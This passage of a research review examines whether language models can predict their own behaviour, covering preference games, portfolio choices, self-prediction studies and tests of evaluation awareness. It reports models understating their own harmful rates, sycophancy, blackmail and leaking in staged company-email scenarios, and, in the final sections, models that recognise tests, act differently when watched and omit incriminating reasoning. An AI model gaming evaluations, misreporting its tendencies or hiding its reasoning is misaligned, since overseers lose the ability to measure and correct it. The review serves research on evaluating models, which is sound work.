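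The models played as if a were close to zero in every game. The researchers also used the one-off answers to forecast behaviour in the last round, where bad planning can't explain a model's choices because no rounds follow. In all three games, the forecasts underestimated how much each of the three models earned for itself. The error was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the benefit.

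These forecasts used the answers directly, like the forecasts of snack sales that did worse than assuming no change. Bernheim and colleagues fixed that problem by fitting a rule to past cases. A similar rule might work here, since the errors in own earnings always went in the same direction. Abels and colleagues did not test one, and three games would be very few for fitting and testing it.

A model's play in one game was a better guide to its play in another than its answers to one-off questions were. For this comparison, the researchers gave the models instructions describing 23 different sets of priorities, from pure self-interest to caring only about the environment. They fitted their formula and a description of how the model makes mistakes and how far it plans ahead to the choices in one game, then used both to forecast choices in a different game. These forecasts were usually at least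 as accurate as forecasts that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly. Priorities estimated from the one-off questions generally matched those from the games less well, especially for money and the environment.

The one-off questions still captured large differences between sets of instructions. Across the 23 sets, estimates from the questions correlated at 0.83 with the priorities in the instructions, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 for those from the games. But the exact weights depended on the situation. Under instructions to care only about money, the estimated weight on money averaged 0.98 in the games and 0.63 in the questions. Under instructions to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

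Ten of the 15 sets of choices came from established experiments on people. The models may have read about those experiments in training and learned which answers look fair, though the study didn't test this. The study also used only one description of each game, and different wording might have changed how the models played. The three models are among the newest tested in this literature, but they are small enough for researchers to run on their own computers, so larger commercial models may play differently.

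### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is the study closest to the surveys of investors. It estimated how 12 models trade off risk against return. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two portfolios, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

This restriction lets researchers see more than they can with a person. Before producing a word, a model gives every possible word a score, and for open models anyone can read the scores. The probability of answering A follows from them:

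P(A) = exp(score of A / t) / sum of exp(score / t) over all possible words

The *temperature*, t, sets how random the answer is. If t is 1 and A scores one point more than B, with every other answer scoring very low, the model answers A about 73% of the time. Economists use a formula of the same form to describe people's choices, but they have to infer the scores from those choices. Buchanan and Foster did the same for commercial models, whose scores are hidden, by asking the questions repeatedly and inferring the scores from the answers.

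They assumed that the value of a portfolio to a model is

value = expected return − b × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

where a higher b means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 20%. With percentages written as fractions, A is worth 0.05 − 0.0125b and B is worth 0.12 − 0.0544b. The two are equal when b is about 1.67, so a model with a higher b prefers A and one with a lower b prefers B. Hundreds of such choices determine b fairly precisely.

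All 12 models were risk-averse, some much more than others, so the same question can lead to quite different portfolios depending on which model answers it. The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely ranked one portfolio above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two changed how strongly many models preferred one of the original pair. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the letters used to label them, so the researchers repeated each question with the letters swapped and combined the results.

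The study doesn't compare the model's answers with its behaviour. The choices are hypothetical, because the model picks a letter and nobody invests anything. The study tests only whether the choices are consistent and what attitude to risk they imply. As with Thurstone's curve for shoes and coats, a good fit shows that the answers are consistent with each other, but it can't show whether a model whose answers are risk-averse would also avoid risk when managing an account.

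A researcher could test whether b predicts each model's trades by giving the model a simulated account in which it can buy the same portfolios. The predictions might well fail, because the models had to answer immediately with one letter, whereas an agent managing money would normally read the news, reason at length and make a series of trades. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. A bank would need to run the same simulated-account test before relying on such a model.

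### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

A model's answers predict its behaviour best when both involve the same decision. Preferences between charities predicted advice about charities very well, but hardly predicted accuracy on a reading test at all. Similarly, answers to questions about one behaviour were better predictors than answers to questions about broad traits.

However, a shared topic isn't enough for ratings to predict behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues based their scenarios directly on the statements the models had rated, and people confirmed that the scenarios matched the statements, but the ratings still didn't predict what the models did. This may be because the statements were general rules, while each scenario included reasons to make an exception. For example, agreeing that people should think before acting doesn't settle what to say to someone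 who has five minutes to buy a ticket.

General self-ratings predict behaviour better in people than in models. In the Dutch study by Bokern and colleagues, they were better than specific paid choices at predicting who owned shares. People may be able to base such a rating on years of watching themselves, but a model normally has no record of its earlier conversations. Its rating must come from its training or the text in front of it, and these may not reflect how it usually behaves.

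Whether models' preferences predicted their behaviour also depended on the kind of behaviour. The preferences predicted what models recommended and refused, but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. Choosing between two charities requires a model to favour one, whereas the quality of a translation depends on many things, and training pushes models to translate well whoever benefits.

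Some of the favourable evidence predicts behaviour from models' choices instead of their statements. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* used models' choices in dilemmas, which Mahajan and colleagues later reused, to infer how the models rank values. The rankings predicted risky behaviour in the same collection of dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The HarmBench result is more impressive because that test looks quite different from the dilemmas. Even apparently harmless values such as care were somewhat predictive. But Slama and colleagues point out that this evidence compares models with one another, so it may help identify the riskier models without showing when any one of them will misbehave.

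Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, also start from choices. They ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then work out how bad each possible mistake would have to be to justify the decision. For example, if a model puts the chance of a disease at 20% and recommends treatment, that decision makes sense only if a missed case is at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This can reveal priorities that the model would not state if asked, though the decisions are still hypothetical.

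The more closely a hypothetical question matches the real situation, the less work it saves. A developer could describe a conversation in full and ask the model what it would say next, but running the conversation would be almost as easy. Short, general questions save the most work, but they have predicted behaviour worst. Hypothetical questions could still be worth asking where a simulation is expensive, as with an agent that works for several days, but only if researchers first show on cheaper cases that the answers predict behaviour better than a forecast made without them.

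## Testing whether a model's answer is about itself

Forecasts of a model's behaviour can be surprisingly accurate without using the model's own answers, because AI assistants resemble one another. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar ideas of good behaviour, so they tend to score poorly in the same exam subjects and give in to the same kinds of pressure. A model can therefore predict its own behaviour fairly well by describing a typical assistant, even if it has no information about how it differs from other assistants.

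An investor's survey answer doesn't help predict that investor's behaviour if it adds nothing to a prediction based on age and income. For a language model, the equivalent baseline is a forecast based on how other models behave. The model's answers are informative about that model in particular only if adding them improves the forecast.

Many favourable results come from studies that didn't check whether one model's answers predict another model's behaviour equally well. For example, Slama and colleagues found that five models' preferences between charities predicted their advice almost perfectly. But if all five models favour the same charities, one model's preferences would also predict another's advice.

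### Nine evaluations with the control built in

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 entries, which are nine distinct models from six companies. Six are small or mid-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). The nine behavioural evaluations come from six sources:

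- *Exam questions* in 57 subjects, used three times. The researchers measured how often a model answers correctly, how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects, and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam awards more points for it.
- *Decisions about people*, such as whether to approve a loan, with the applicant's age, sex and race varied.
- *Statements under pressure*, where the instructions push the model to contradict something it believes.
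- *Forbidden tools*, where a model under growing pressure can finish its task with a tool it has been told not to use.
- *An airline's service desk*, used twice. A simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids, and the model may make the forbidden change or hand the customer to a human.
- *Company emails* that give the model an opportunity for blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die.

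The researchers measured how often a behaviour occurred in each condition, such as each exam subject. They then asked for a prediction of each rate and correlated the predicted and measured rates across conditions, separately for each model and evaluation.

Noise in the measured rates limits the correlations, as it did with Contreras's human ratings. Suppose a model answers 15 questions in a subject correctly and would drop 40% of such answers in the long run. With only 15 answers, the measured rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. If the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured rates have a reliability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.016), or about 0.71. The noise ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.85.

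Blandfort and Pawar estimated each ceiling by treating the measured rates as the true ones, simulating pairs of fresh measurements and correlating them. The ceilings are probably slightly too high, because the measured rates already contain noise. The researchers left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, six because the measurements were too unreliable and nine because the model never showed the behaviour in any test condition.

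They also guarded against choosing methods that had succeeded by luck. For eight of the evaluations, they used some of the conditions to pick the best wording for each question and set aside the rest as a test set. Before scoring any predictions on the test set, they wrote down 13 expected results. Nine came out as expected, one partly did and three did not. One of the failures concerned models' answers about forbidden tools and exam accuracy. On the first set of conditions, these answers had correlated more strongly with the models' own behaviour than with other models' behaviour, by 0.21 and 0.17. On the test set, the differences were −0.11 and 0.03.

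### Llama's answers about giving way

The sycophancy evaluation resembles the example of a user who keeps objecting to a correct answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the test set covered 23 exam subjects. The researchers asked the model up to 20 questions in each, objected to its correct answers, and measured how often it switched to the wrong option they suggested.

The researchers then described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Its estimate was 0 for every subject. The subjects can't be ranked from identical estimates, so this counts as a correlation of zero.

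Next, they showed Llama the exact questions and objections used in the measurement and asked what it would do on each. They averaged these predictions within each subject, and the averages had a correlation of 0.20 with its real behaviour. Finally, they ignored Llama's answers and predicted how often it would give way in each subject from the other models' average rate, which gave a correlation of 0.37. The other models' behaviour was therefore a better guide to where Llama would give way than Llama's own predictions, even when Llama had seen the test material.

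The table shows the average correlations across all models and evaluations. The *generic-agent question* is the same question asked about "capable AI agents in general".

| Basis of the forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Generic-agent question, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model's answer about itself, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
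| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Generic-agent question, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Information helped the models a lot, but asking about the model itself did not help. With the exact items, answers about the model did 0.03 worse than answers about agents in general (95% interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better).

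The question about agents in general still described the situation as happening to "you", so the model could have been predicting its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models by rewriting the descriptions without "you". When the models had only a description, the correlations were 0.07 for the question about the model itself and 0.06 for the question about agents in general. With the exact items, they were 0.37 and 0.38.

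The models also made no special use of their own records. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, did better with the same records (0.28 compared with 0.19), though it may be better at reading them. In a fairer comparison, each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 with a model's own record and 0.25 with another's.

The 0.35 correlation for other models' answers overstates their advantage over a model's own answers, because averaging many models' answers cancels some of their individual noise. Comparing each model's answers with other models' behaviour avoids this problem. On average, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

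### What is left after allowing for other models

A model can only reveal something about itself if its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation between conditions is specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.85, the share is about 0.38. For exam accuracy the share was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard, so a model had little room to show self-knowledge. For forbidden changes at the airline desk it was about 0.97, but the airline evaluations had only seven test conditions per model, so each correlation is very imprecise. The decisions about people are a better test, because their share was also high and most models had 33 usable conditions. With the exact items, the correlation for these decisions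 was 0.26 both for answers about the model itself and for answers to the generic-agent question.

The researchers also calculated a partial correlation that controlled for other models' behaviour, as an economist controls for age and income. Answers based on a description added no detectable predictive power (0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14). Answers based on the exact items added a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly for decisions about people and for sycophancy.

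Even the 0.12 may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model may notice something in an exam question that affects many assistants but not those in the comparison group. Blandfort and Pawar therefore checked whether a model gave a higher answer about itself than about agents in general in the conditions where it showed more of the behaviour than other models did. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

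### The flattering shift

Asking about the model itself did affect the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, answers were lower for the model itself than for agents in general, by 15 percentage points when based on a description and by 9 points when based on the exact items. For exam accuracy, the models gave themselves higher rates than other agents, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

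One cause may be that the two questions invite different kinds of answer. A model asked what it would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", and gives a rate of exactly zero, whereas a model asked about agents in general is more likely to estimate a frequency. In the experiment with different wordings, 72% of the smaller models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed.

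Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-agent question because it removes most of the average understatement, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. The typical error was 25 points for answers about the model itself and 27 for answers about agents in general when models worked from a description, and 23 and 24 points when they had the exact items. On the exam that rewards wrong answers, models asked from a description understated their own rate by 2 points on average but overstated it by 31 when asked about agents in general. The generic-agent question is therefore a way to avoid a flattering bias in the average, but a company still shouldn't assume any single figure is accurate.

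### Larger models and the limits of the study

The three most capable models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than the smaller ones did. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the difference in correlation when models answered from a description was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. With reasoning turned on, two of the three models predicted better from the exact items, but their answers to the generic-agent question also improved.

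A correlation also can't measure the accuracy of a correct answer that never changes. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in the company-email scenarios, across 24 conditions with 20 runs each. If such a model says it would never blackmail anyone, its answer is consistent with its behaviour in these tests, but the study has to exclude it because that behaviour doesn't vary between conditions. The results therefore describe behaviour that models show in some situations and not in others, and provide little evidence about whether the safest models' flat denials are true.

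Blandfort and Pawar list other limits. They used only low-effort reasoning and only public evaluations, and the models may have been trained on descriptions of those evaluations. A single number may omit conditions that a fuller reply would have included. Their controls can't detect whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Nor can they fully separate a model that lacks the information from one that withholds it. In the airline and forbidden-tool evaluations, even the "exact items" showed only the start of a long interaction, so a poor prediction may reflect the difficulty of forecasting many steps ahead.

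### The case for self-knowledge

The best-known evidence that models have information about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They *fine-tuned* models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were questions about the model's own replies, such as what the second character of its answer to a certain prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The researchers ran the model on the prompts to get the correct answers.

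After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted such properties of its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. Self-prediction was also more accurate when the roles were swapped, with GPT-4o predicting its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicting them correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%, however many examples it was trained on. Each model therefore seems to have used something about itself that the examples did not contain.

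In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies. The training included no questions about how its behaviour had changed. When the new behaviour differed from the old, the model's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier self should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

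Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model's advantage over another model in predicting its own behaviour may only reflect similarity. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data in different ways, so GPT-4o may predict Llama less well because it is a different kind of model. A convincing test would therefore compare the model with one that is nearly identical to it.

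The researchers ran such a test on 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They took pairs of sentences, such as a correct sentence and an ungrammatical variant, and measured which one each model gave a higher probability, and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another version of the same model.

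A model's answers matched similar models' probabilities about as well as its own. Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models'. The match was weak even within a single model, with no correlation above 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next in a text, gave the same result.

This weakens the argument from *Looking Inward* but doesn't refute its results. Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict their own behaviour, and they tested only open models on questions about language. They accept that larger commercial models might do better. They don't explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour, though similarity might be the reason, since a changed model is still more similar to itself than to its old version.

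Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would affect their replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training on thousands of such experiments improved models' predictions, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on the other's experimental results, they predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves, so the useful information was in the results, where another model could learn it too.

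By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal processing explained it better than other models did, including more capable ones. Other models did better the more they resembled the one they were explaining, as the argument from similarity implies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites an experiment in which models predicted their own temperature setting no better than they predicted other models'.

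The strongest recent evidence in favour concerns explanations. In the experiments of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model made a judgement, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then predicted the first one's judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers scored the explanation by the share of the possible improvement it delivered:

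gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, removing a fifth of the errors, scores 0.20. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had made the same judgement, even when the other model was stronger.

Similarity could account for some of that advantage too. Two models may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, and each will probably explain it with the reasons that affect its own judgements. But the explanation is still useful for forecasting a model's behaviour, whatever produced it.

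In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model that gave it, the explanation was so misleading that it led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, chose not to swerve when this meant four men would die instead of four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Some of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions. The report must depend on internal states and not just on cues in the input, and the model must represent those states as its own states, instead of merely using them. They re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models,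 so those studies don't meet the first condition. (Experiments in which researchers inject a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices test a different kind of introspection.)

Singh and colleagues accept that the self-prediction in *Looking Inward* may meet the first condition. But the model could have made its prediction by starting to compute its reply and reading off the second character, which wouldn't meet the second condition. A forecaster needs only the first condition, since a prediction made this way can be just as accurate.

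### One reply and a general tendency

Predicting one reply is different from knowing a general tendency. Someone offered tea may know they will refuse it but not know how often they refused it last year. Similarly, a model that can predict the second character of its next reply may be unable to estimate how often it gives in to users.

*Looking Inward* itself found signs of this limit. Even after training, models could not beat a simple guess when predicting the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when challenged, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate.

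Blandfort and Pawar tested the difference by giving four models similar training on single replies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single replies rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its general answers and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3 30B's accuracy rose from 34% to 70%, while its correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

They suggest a reason but haven't yet tested it. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the reply it will give, and training can teach it to report that information. But no single computation contains information about how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. Training can only teach it to associate a kind of situation with a number, which won't help with other kinds of situation.

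The favourable and unfavourable results can both be right. *Looking Inward* asked about one reply to a prompt the model could see, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* looked at cases very close to a decision the model had made. A developer who asks "Would you ever deceive a user?" is asking about a tendency across many situations, and so far models have shown little knowledge of their own tendencies.

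### Training on the record moves the target

Developers could try to teach a model about its own tendencies by measuring its behaviour and fine-tuning it on the results. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the behaviour, so the model may end up accurately describing how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using a measure of how readily each one says yes. If a model claims a habit 70% of the time when "yes" means it has the habit, but 50% of the time when "no" does, the gap is 20 percentage points. This gap differs a lot between models, so a model can't predict its own gap from a general idea of AI assistants.

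Training improved every model's predictions of its gap in new categories of question, but the gaps also changed, by an average of about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and about 5 in Gemma 4 31B. The predictions' accuracy therefore depends on whether researchers compare them with the model's behaviour before or after training. The two correlations differed by 0.20 for Llama and by less than 0.01 for Gemma. Researchers could measure the behaviour again, retrain the model and repeat until the behaviour stops changing, but the study covered only one round.

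Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behaviour more typical. After Gemma was trained on a record of its own behaviour, the correlation between how it said it treats different groups of people and how it actually treated them rose by 0.41. But the forecast of Gemma's behaviour from other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, although it never used Gemma's answers. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about 0.29 that is specific to Gemma. The gain did not carry over to sycophancy, where Gemma's answers matched its behaviour less well than before.

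### Running the model instead of asking it

A program can find out what a language model would do in a situation by running a copy of the model in it, which isn't possible with a person. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) compared this approach with asking the model to imagine the situation. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and varied the person's race and sex. They also ran each case with race and sex removed to see what each model would decide without that information.

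They then told the models, in various ways, to decide fairly. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the model's real answer without the information, measured in log-odds. Each additional point multiplies the odds of a yes, or of a no, by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.5 | 4.6 |
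| Say what you would decide if you didn't know | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Read a version without race and sex, and consider only that | 3.8 | 7.3 |

The fourth instruction is a hypothetical question about the model's own behaviour, and it produced the worst answers. Letting the model decide with all the information gave a much better estimate of what it would have decided with some of it withheld. Some of the instructions did reduce the average difference between groups, so they had some use for fairness. The large figures don't mean that most decisions changed, because a model that goes from 95% to 99.9% certain of a yes still answers yes.

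Christian and Mazor's alternative, *self-blinding*, was to let the model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the original conversation. If the prompt leaves out race and sex, the copy's answer is what the model actually says without that information, so the model doesn't have to imagine it. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it and no longer significantly favoured any group.

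The models were worse at using the method unaided. When told to ignore race and sex or to imagine not knowing them, GPT-4.1 called a copy of itself in only 24 to 35% of cases, and Qwen did so in 8 to 30%. Their prompts to the copies sometimes included "he" or "she", or left out the question.

The models also didn't always accept the copy's answer. In a second experiment, they judged 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties, such as one between flatmates about washing up. The copy wasn't told which party was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user, and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but a preference for the user's side can produce this difference without any intention to flatter.

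Running the model works well when the whole situation fits into a prompt, a run takes little compute and the result can do no harm, as with loan decisions, exam questions and short conversations. The copy being tested also needs the same system prompt and tools as the model in use, and enough runs to measure how often it behaves a given way. When these conditions are met, there is little reason to ask the model for a prediction, as Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out about their own tasks. They study those tasks because researchers can check the answers, and they hope to learn something about questions whose answers can't be checked.

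If the exact situation isn't available, researchers can run the model on an imitation, but this is much less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from a description of each condition, and measured how the tested models behaved in them. The average correlation between behaviour in these scenarios and behaviour in the real evaluation was only 0.14. It didn't improve when the model writing the scenarios could see real test items (0.11).

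The company emails were an exception. Imitations of them written from a description gave a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking the models about themselves. Imitations written with the real emails in view did worse, at 0.27. They copied the format of an inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to act badly. In imitations of the scenario where a person could die, the models almost always behaved well, although the rate of harmful behaviour in the original reached 85% in some cases.

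Blandfort and Pawar suggest using measurements of a similar model or a generic-agent question for situations that nobody can run. Measurements of a similar model gave much better forecasts in their study, but anyone who can put a similar model through a situation can usually test the model itself. These measurements are therefore most useful before a model is finished or when its developer won't give access to it. The generic-agent question needs no measurements, but its correlations with a model's behaviour were 0.16 from a description and 0.28 from the exact items, so it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in that behaviour.

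## What goes wrong when the model recognises a test

Running a model in a situation is usually more informative than asking what it would do, but only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use. All three checks compare hypothetical answers with real acts, but researchers stage those acts on every rung of the ladder below ordinary deployment. A model that recognises the staging may do what seems right or what the testers seem to want. Its behaviour is then a second hypothetical answer, given in tool calls instead of words. If the two answers agree, the model is consistent under observation, but it may still act differently when people use it.

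*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than used. The model may write in its reasoning that a scene looks artificial, or the only sign may be internal activity that differs between test-like and ordinary text. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

### How a wrong answer can pass

Suppose a developer asks a model how often it would report a task as finished when it wasn't, and the model says 2%. In fact it does this in 2% of the cases it takes for tests and 20% of the cases it takes for real. If p is the share of cases that it takes for tests, then

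rate of false reports = p × 2% + (1 − p) × 20%

Suppose a model says it would show a behaviour in 2% of cases, and it does so in 2% of the cases it takes for tests and 20% of the cases it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of staged runs as tests, the measured rate is 1.8% + 2%, or 3.8%. With 200 runs, the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points, so the model's answer of 2% appears accurate. If the model mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, the rate in actual use is 0.1% + 19%, or 19.1%. That is almost ten times the model's answer, which the test seemed to confirm.

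Subtracting one rate from the other shows what the error depends on:

real rate − measured rate = (20% − 2%) × (90% − 5%) = 15.3 percentage points

The first bracket is how much the model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested, and the second is how well it can tell tests from real use. If either is zero, the test gives the right rate. This is the case for a model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless, and for one that suspects a test as often in real use as it does during tests.

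Recognition can also spoil the other two checks. Suppose the same model faces two kinds of situation, and recognises 95% of the runs as tests when the staging is crude but only 50% when it is more realistic. The measured rates are 2.9% and 11%, although the model would behave identically if it believed both situations were real. A correlation across such conditions partly reflects how convincing the staging is. A forecasting rule fitted to staged runs may also predict held-out runs well but fail in real use, because the held-out runs are tests too.

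Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If the model recognises 90% of them, a measured rate of 3.8% is consistent with a model that misbehaves in 3.8% of cases whether or not it believes it is being tested. It is equally consistent with a model that never misbehaves in tests it recognises but does so in 38% of other cases, which would mean a rate of about 36% in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It distinguishes a model that has only picked up habits tied to test-like text from one that pursues different aims in and out of tests, but behaviour in the tests can't show which kind a model is.

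### How well models can tell

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test interactions and 333 real ones. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer, with Anthropic's rising from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

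The invented model, which recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, would score about 0.93. A model that recognised 80% of tests and mistook 20% of real cases would score 0.80, well within the range Li and colleagues found. If this second model misbehaved in 2% of the cases it thought were tests and 20% of those it thought were real, its measured rate would be 5.6% and its real rate 16.4%, so recognition can hide most of a problem without being nearly perfect.

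Open-weights models can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger ones do this better than smaller ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports findings from the laboratory Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

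The AUROC measures how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but the model may do this less when unprompted. For example, a model repairing a program may never assess whether the program is real. The question itself may also lead the model to rate every record as more likely to be a test. This would not change the AUROC if all the scores rose equally, but Li and colleagues accept that they might not. No one has established that models answer these questions honestly, either.

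The answers also depend on what the question asks. GPT-5.4 usually judged that records from two benchmarks of realistic work had originated as tests, but when asked about the motive behind the same records, it almost always said someone wanted a practical task done. Either judgement could be the one that affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that their results barely correlated. No single published figure can therefore be used for p in the formula.

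### What models leave unsaid

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this reasoning for remarks about tests. The search takes little effort, but it misses cases where a model recognises a test and its written reasoning contains no remark about it.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of test recognition in the replies and internal activity of six open models. They collected three replies to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, and another language model scored how clearly each reply showed that the model thought it was being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored zero. Yet a simple measure of internal activity distinguished prompts of this kind from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

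Prompts that looked more test-like internally were, at most, slightly more likely to draw remarks about tests. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen measure of internal activity. However, the models made so few remarks that there was little variation for any measure to correlate with. Blandfort and Pawar could likewise learn little from models that always denied misbehaving. The honesty prompts also differ from users' prompts in style and subject, which may explain some of the internal difference.

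In two of the models, Heidari and colleagues followed the distinction between tests and use through training. It was present before developers trained the models to act as assistants, and it became clearer during the first stage of that training. A developer may therefore end up with a model that distinguishes tests from use without training it to.

Developers can make similar measurements on their own commercial models, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, 6.5% of the model's turns in behavioural tests had internal signs of awareness that it didn't mention, and only 0.3% had internal signs along with a mention of a test. Someone reading only the model's words would have missed more than nine in ten of the turns with a clear internal sign. The internal measure evidently misses cases too, since in another 0.8%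 of turns the model mentioned a test without a matching internal sign.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI uses the term *verbalized metagaming* for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It counts a case as *oversight gaming* only if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result means. If the rate of either falls, the model could be gaming its tests less or just writing less about doing so.

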